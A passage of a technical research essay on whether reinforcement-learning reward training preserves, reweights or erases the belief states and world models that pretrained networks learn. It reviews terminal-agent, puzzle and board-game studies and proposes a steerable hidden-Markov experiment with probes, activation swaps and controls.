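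Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, make a stronger case that agents trained on reward neglect to model their environment. They trained small language models on grid puzzles written in text notation unfamiliar to the models. On FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes, training on task reward raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate from 17.2% to 22.1% but lowered its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts from 49.2% to 30.7%. When they first trained the model to describe the current state and predict the next one, and then trained it on task reward, the two figures reached 70.9% and 75.0%.

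Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to limited knowledge of the environment's states and rules. However, as with Tülu, a policy can narrow without losing knowledge. The benefit of their method comes partly from adding coordinates to the prompt and partly from training on state prediction. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets raised single-attempt success after task-reward training from 25.6% to 52.7%. Training on state prediction raised it only a little further, to 59.8%. On FrozenLake, the coordinates helped little, and prediction training produced most of the gain.

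As on the Rubik's Cube, models with more knowledge of their environment often improve more from reward training, but this doesn't show whether the training preserves that knowledge.

### Environment prediction before and after task reward

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) made the missing measurement in agents trained to complete tasks in a computer terminal. The transcript alternates between the agent's commands and the terminal's output. GRPO normally updates the model only on the tokens the agent wrote, so the model reads the output as context but isn't trained to predict it. ECHO adds a next-token loss on the output.

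To test how well each agent predicted the terminal's responses, the researchers took 2,168 transcripts from a stronger model and measured the probability the agent assigned to the actual responses. Using the same transcripts for every agent keeps the comparison fair.

Training on task reward alone barely changed these predictions, although it raised the success rate on held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 35.3% to 60.3% for Qwen3-14B. Adding the prediction loss raised success further, to 63.7% and 65.0% respectively. It also reduced the smaller model's cross-entropy on those tasks from 0.29 to 0.07, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability of each output token rose from 75% to 93%.

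This is the best evidence that task reward neither builds nor destroys much of a language model's ability to predict its environment. The runs had no KL penalty, so the ability didn't depend on anchoring the model to its original version. The same network can therefore predict the terminal's tokens about as accurately as before, even though reward has turned its outputs at its own tokens from predictions into choices of what to do.

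However, the training pressure in these runs was fairly weak. They lasted 500 steps at a low learning rate, and the 8B model often succeeded on fewer than 15% of attempts, so many groups of attempts provided no training signal. There is also weak evidence that stronger pressure could have a different effect. When Shrivastava and colleagues gave the prediction loss a very small weight, that loss sometimes rose during training. But each agent was predicting responses to its own changing commands, so the loss might have risen because those responses became harder to predict. When the weight was too large, some agents drifted into useless commands whose output was easy to predict.

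An average over tokens could also hide the loss of a specific belief. Terminal output depends on hidden facts such as which files exist and which programs are running, but most of its tokens are easy to predict without them. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on whether a certain file exists, and training takes the model from certainty about this to a 50–50 guess. The average cross-entropy would rise by only 0.007, from 0.29 to 0.297. A researcher could test for such a loss more closely by reading these facts directly from the machine and probing the model's activations for them, but the ECHO comparison covers only the model's predictions.

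## The experiment that would settle the question

Six published comparisons come closest to directly testing what reward training does to a belief state or world model, but each leaves something out.

| Test | Is the correct state known? | Does it isolate reward training? | Did anyone refit probes afterwards? | Did anyone test use by intervention? | Do actions change later inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
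| Li and colleagues, small networks | yes | yes | yes | before and after | no |
| Li and colleagues, letter task in Qwen3 | yes | yes | yes | before and after | no |
| Li and colleagues, released Qwen pairs | yes | no | yes | before and after | no |
| Gupta and Leslie, Rubik's Cube | yes | yes | no | before only | yes |
| Nagar and Tan, tic-tac-toe | yes, from the prompt | yes | yes | after only | no |
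| Shrivastava and colleagues, terminal agents | no | yes | no | no | yes |

Apart from the recurrent agents trained from scratch, the only models here whose actions changed what they read next were the cube solvers and the terminal agents, and nobody fitted a probe to either after reward training. The recurrent agents acted in environments where the correct belief was known, but they weren't pretrained, so they can't show whether a pretrained belief survives. The missing experiment is to train a network on prediction until it learns the correct belief, train it further with rewards for acting over many steps, and then measure the belief again.

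### Why nobody has run it

One-token decisions are easier to interpret. Li, Zheng and colleagues' small networks read the same histories before and after training, so any change in a probe score had to come from the network. When reward depends on many steps, training might change which distinctions a model's decisions depend on, or only which beliefs the model encounters. Nagar and Tan could label every tic-tac-toe position with its best moves, so they didn't need to play games out during training. Gupta and Leslie asked whether a good world model helps reward training, so they needed to measure the world model only beforehand. Their code is public, so someone else could probe the model after training as well.

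The theory also doesn't cover this case, since Simplex states it for networks trained on next-token prediction. In episode 36 of the podcast AXRP, in 2024, Filan asked Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, who had worked on the original Mess3 paper, how the theory might extend to systems that act. Shai said that the mathematics of interacting systems was "so far not what we've applied to neural networks". Riechers called the existing work on agents preliminary and said that they were excited about it but didn't have the capacity to pursue it. They have since listed "interpretability on RL models" among possible projects for researchers they supervise through MATS, a mentoring programme. None of this suggests that they expect a particular answer.

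### Beliefs that depend on actions

A hidden Markov model emits tokens without taking any input. An environment that responds to an agent needs a transducer, which Boyd and colleagues define by the probability of emitting output y and moving to state r′, given input x and current state r. Here the input is the agent's action a. Each pair of action and output has its own table T(y|a), and the belief update becomes

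η′ = η T(y|a) / (η T(y|a) **1**).

In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), multiplying the belief by the tables gives the probability of any future text. The same product now gives the probability of any sequence of responses to any sequence of actions. Two histories therefore need separate representations if some course of action, even one the agent never takes, would reveal a difference between them. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) develops the theory of the ε-transducer, the minimal machine that keeps such histories separate.

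A small change to Mess3 shows how actions affect beliefs. Before each letter, the agent chooses between two moves. "Hold" leaves the process alone. "Turn" shifts the hidden state from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 or from 3 to 1 before the process continues as usual. Suppose an observer starts out knowing nothing about the state, sees A, and so holds the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The next letter is B. If the agent held, the new belief is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052), as in ordinary Mess3. If the agent turned, the new belief is (0.013, 0.975, 0.013), because the turn had probably moved the process to state 2, which made B the most likely letter. A researcher who calculated beliefs from the letters alone would therefore fit probes to the wrong target.

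Actions also change which distinctions matter to the reward. A model rewarded for a single answer about whether the process is in state 1 can treat the beliefs (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) alike, so the difference between them is reward-null. That difference does affect the reward if an agent instead earns one point for every A. Under the first belief, the next letter is A with probability 0.25 whichever move the agent makes. Under the second, turning raises that probability to 0.51, because state 3 is one turn away from state 1. In a multi-step task, a difference between beliefs is reward-null only if no sequence of moves could turn it into a difference in reward.

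The script that generates the pretraining moves must use only the visible history. If the moves came from a player who could see the hidden state and turned only in state 3, a network trained on those transcripts would learn that a turn is evidence of state 3. When the network later selected its own moves, it would treat its turns as evidence of state 3, even though they reveal nothing about the hidden state.

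### A steerable process with a part that never pays

No part of the steerable Mess3 is permanently reward-null, so the design needs a second variable. It can use the nuisance variable from Li and colleagues' main process, adding that variable's symbol, 0 or 1, to each letter as a bit. The reward and the moves neither affect this variable nor depend on it. Six of the belief's eight dimensions are then reward-null, as before, but now at any horizon, and half of those six don't affect the next-token forecast.

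The experiment also needs equally good actions for the model to choose between, because an anchor should affect that choice. Each move therefore has two names with identical effects. In the pretraining transcripts, the script picks hold or turn at random, then uses the move's second name with a probability equal to the correct forecast that the next bit will be 1. The base model has to track the nuisance variable to predict the names, although the choice of name never affects the reward.

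The steps are then as follows.

1. Generate transcripts of 64 turns, each consisting of an action and the environment's response, and pretrain until the loss is within about 0.0005 nats of the Bayesian optimum at both kinds of position.
2. Check the base model with probes and interventions. A distinction it doesn't represent or use can't be lost later.
3. Let the model choose the actions while the environment supplies the responses. After 64 turns, reward it with the number of As, and update it only on its own action tokens.
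4. Repeat this with β at 1, 0.3, 0.04, 0.01, 0.003, 0.001 and 0, and train past the point where the reward stops improving.

The strength of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. If one laboratory counts the As and another divides the count by 64, the same β is 64 times as strong in the second. With four action tokens, training can calculate the KL exactly and avoid the faulty estimators described earlier. It should also subtract the penalty from the episode's return, because an early move affects which situations the model reaches later and how far it departs from the base model there.

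The anchored optimum for this task can be computed. Let n be the number of turns left and m a move. The value of a belief, and of a move given that belief, are

V_n(η) = β log Σ_m ½ exp(Q_n(η, m)/β),

Q_n(η, m) = P(A | η, m) + average over responses of V_{n−1}(η′),

with V_0 = 0. Here η can be just the belief about the steerable state, so a fine grid on the triangle is enough to tabulate both functions. Q then takes the place of the expected reward in the formula for the anchored optimum. The two names of a move share the same Q, so the anchor identity protects the odds between them at every turn.

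### Controls

Several kinds of training could change the belief for reasons that have nothing to do with reward, so the experiment needs comparisons with the following:

- **More prediction.** One copy of the base model continues pretraining for as many steps as the reward run, which measures ordinary drift. Another receives the reward together with a next-token loss on the environment's responses.
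- **Supervised tuning at matched reward.** A script that knows the process plays the best move and chooses its name by tossing a coin. The comparison uses the checkpoint whose average reward equals that of the reward-trained model.
- **An untrained network.** Probes on random weights show how much of their score comes from the input tokens. The same network trained on reward from scratch shows what reward can build unaided.
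- **A recurrent network.** It can't reread earlier tokens, so a distinction missing from its state is gone.

The number of pretrained models matters more than the number of random seeds, since the one-token results varied mostly between pretrained models. If an outcome occurs in 30% of pretrained models, there is a 34% chance that a study of three models will miss it, but only a 3% chance with ten. Ten models with three seeds each would be a better use of computing time than three models with ten seeds each.

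### Comparing models on the same histories

Reward training will change which states the process visits most. For example, an agent rewarded for As learns to keep the process in state 1, so its beliefs cluster near one corner of the triangle. This alone can lower a probe's score, as it could for the board probes. Suppose a probe's squared error stays at 0.01 on every history. If the belief in state 1 has a variance of 0.10 across the base model's histories but only 0.02 across the trained agent's, R² falls from 0.90 to 0.50.

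The remedy is to record a set of transcripts from each model and run both models on both sets. A difference between the sets that appears in both models comes from the histories, while a difference between the models on the same transcripts comes from the network. The probes for both models should be fitted on the base model's transcripts, because the base model chooses its moves at random and so reaches parts of the triangle that the trained agent avoids.

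This arrangement can also reveal a partial loss, in which the trained agent tracks the belief well on its own transcripts but badly on the base model's, perhaps because it has lost a skill it no longer needs. Testing each model only on its own transcripts would miss this loss, and testing both only on the base model's would make it look larger than it is.

The twins in each intervention pair should contain the same moves and letters but different bits. The researcher compares the models' action probabilities at a given turn, then swaps the nuisance part of the activations. The researcher then forces the same moves in both runs and compares the later forecasts with the exact Bayesian ones. If each twin continued with its own moves, the two runs would soon be in different situations and the comparison would mean little.

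### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

The trained network may keep the original belief and still use all of it, or it may instead represent the belief that fits a world reweighted by the reward. It may also reroute or erase the unrewarded distinctions.

The reweighted belief needs to be defined more carefully here than when the model wrote every token. Training can't reweight the environment's responses, so the original belief about the hidden state, given the moves and letters, is still correct. The reweighted belief is that of an observer who sees only transcripts filtered by reward and would mistake the agent's good luck for a property of the environment.

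The two give sharply different forecasts of the next letter. An agent with no information about the state and many turns left will hold when β = 0.3. The chance that the next letter is A is then one third, but in the filtered transcripts it is 0.95. This forecast is easy to read off because the network still has an output at the positions where the environment responds, although the reward never trains it there.

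| Outcome | Forecast of the response | Refitted probes | Swapping the nuisance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original belief kept and used | matches the real process | recover the original belief, including the nuisance part | changes the choice of name and later forecasts, as in the base model |
| Reweighted belief | expects too many As | fit the tilted belief better than the original | still changes both |
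| Unrewarded distinctions rerouted | right for letters, perhaps wrong for bits | recover the nuisance part | barely changes the choice of name |
| Unrewarded distinctions erased | right for letters, wrong for bits | fail on the lost part | changes nothing that depends on the lost part |

Post-training may affect different parts of the belief differently, so the results for each part should be reported separately. Based on the one-token evidence, the most likely result is the first outcome with a strong anchor and the third without one, plus some erosion of the invisible part. A distinction should count as lost only if a nonlinear probe also fails to find it and the network relearns it no faster than an untrained network would.

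In a companion run, the model would write the letters as well as the moves. The reweighted geometry is the correct one in that setting, so the run would test whether the model represents it. Given the number of turns left, the reweighted belief contains the same information as the original, so only the shape of the geometry can distinguish them. Simplex has made such comparisons before. It trained networks on processes that would need infinitely many ordinary hidden states but only a few states of a more general, quantum-like kind, and found the geometry of the more general states in the activations. To check that the probes can detect reweighting at all, researchers could train one control network to predict the filtered transcripts directly.

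### What would count against the predictor description

With an anchor, a trained agent would have to predict a source consisting of the calculated optimal policy acting in an unchanged environment. The predictor description holds if the agent's action probabilities match that policy and its forecasts of the environment stay correct.

Several results would narrow the question without settling it. An agent might choose arbitrarily between the names of a move and still forecast the responses correctly. It would then predict its environment but not its own actions, which is roughly how the terminal agents looked. An agent that had lost only the invisible part of the nuisance belief would still predict the next token well, but would do worse further ahead. An agent that expected an A with probability 0.95 after holding in ignorance would be making a definite prediction, but about a world more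 favorable than the real one.

The claim would be refuted only if an anchored agent, trained long enough to reach its optimum, still took actions far from the calculated probabilities and made forecasts that fit neither the real process nor the filtered one. The forecasts could reasonably be counted as failures if, on histories the base model handled well, they were no better than the best forecast based on only the last two turns. The failure should also recur in most of the pretrained models. Stopping training too early could produce a false refutation, as the language model's slow return at β = 0.04 showed.

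At β = 0 the objective doesn't specify a source. The obvious candidate is the limit as β approaches 0, where the agent plays only the best moves but keeps the base model's odds between their names, but this has already failed for one-token decisions in both small transformers and language models. It would probably fail here too, though it's hard to guess in which direction.

### A version for Othello

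The same experiment can start from a network that already plays a real game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues stress that they didn't train Othello-GPT to play well or to win, so reward training would give it a new objective. *MetaOthello* (2026) provides public game software, trained networks, board probes and intervention code. Its networks have eight layers of width 512, and each single-game network was trained for 250 passes through 20 million games, about 1.2 million updates at its batch size. Starting from these networks avoids nearly all of that training.

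The network would play one side against an opponent who moves at random. When the opponent has k legal moves, the correct forecast always gives each a probability of 1/k. The network's output on the opponent's turns would therefore still show how well it predicts, even as reward changes how it plays on its own turns. Self-play would be more natural, but the opponent's behaviour would change during training, and so would the correct forecast.

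Rewarding wins is a poor way to find out what disappears, because almost any disc can affect the result. A second group of networks should receive a reward that ignores part of the board, such as one point for ending the game with more discs than the opponent in the left-hand four columns. The right half can still matter, since a disc there can help to flip a row that reaches into the left half.

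Exhaustive search can identify which discs are irrelevant in a given position. Ten empty squares can be filled in at most 10!, or about 3.6 million, orders. For each disc, a program can reverse the colour and check whether every available move still has the same expected reward, assuming best play afterwards. If so, the disc's colour is reward-null in that position. It is also next-token-invisible if the legal moves stay the same. A pilot search would have to confirm that such discs are common enough to study.

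After training, the researcher refits the board probes and compares their accuracy on relevant and irrelevant discs, using the same games for the base and trained networks. The base network is needed for comparison because networks that predict Othello moves already tend to confuse boards with the same legal moves. The researcher then reverses an irrelevant disc's colour in the activations, forces a continuation in which that colour eventually decides whether a move is legal, and checks whether the network's forecast matches the edited board. If the base network's forecast matches and the trained network's doesn't, while a refitted probe can still recover the disc's colour from the trained network, reward training has left the information in place but removed its influence on the forecast.

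A failed edit might mean only that the model stores the disc in several places. A stronger test is to replace the activations at every layer and earlier position with those from a real game that reached the other board. Shai told Filan that he hoped to recast Othello-GPT's games as a hidden Markov process to explain which properties of the board its activations represent linearly. That would give the Othello experiment a predicted geometry to compare with, as well as a list of squares.

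Poker would be a useful step between the two versions. Kamel and colleagues simulated their hands, using a known rule to turn a player's estimated chances into decisions. In a two-player version, a program could calculate the exact belief about the opponent's two cards by checking at most 1,225 possible pairs against the bets so far. The hidden state would be uncertain, as in Mess3, but the game would be one that people play.

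### Cost, and the distance to frontier models

The steerable process can be studied with little compute, using transformers the size of Li and colleagues'. Those have fewer than a million weights and needed 40,000 steps of pretraining and usually 5,000 of post-training. Seven anchor strengths, ten pretrained models and three seeds make 210 reward runs, not counting the controls. Learning from one score after 64 turns will take longer than learning from one-token decisions, but a university group could still run the experiment. The Othello networks are larger, at about 25 million parameters according to Singh and colleagues, and each update requires complete games, so that version would probably need to have fewer runs.

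Neither version of the experiment could establish what happens in a frontier model, which has no exact belief to recover and no exact list of distinctions that the rewards ignore. A frontier model is also rewarded on many tasks, and some may require distinctions that others don't need. Training on many tasks could protect much more of the belief than a single narrow reward does, but it could also produce conflicts that a single reward never creates.

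Frontier models also write long passages of reasoning before they answer. They can write down their estimate of a situation and refer to it later, so a belief that seems to vanish from the activations at one position may be recorded in the text. The agents in both experiments can't do this because they have no extra tokens for reasoning.

The results may also not generalise across model sizes. In the one-token results, small transformers and language models departed from their base preferences in opposite directions. Running the steerable process inside the prompt of an open language model would partly address this, since the model could infer the process from the first part of the transcript and then act in it. If an anchored model still lost its belief, the protection that the theory predicts would be unreliable even under the easiest conditions, where every probability is known and the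 optimum is calculated in advance. If it kept the belief, the result would apply only to that model, reward and length of training.
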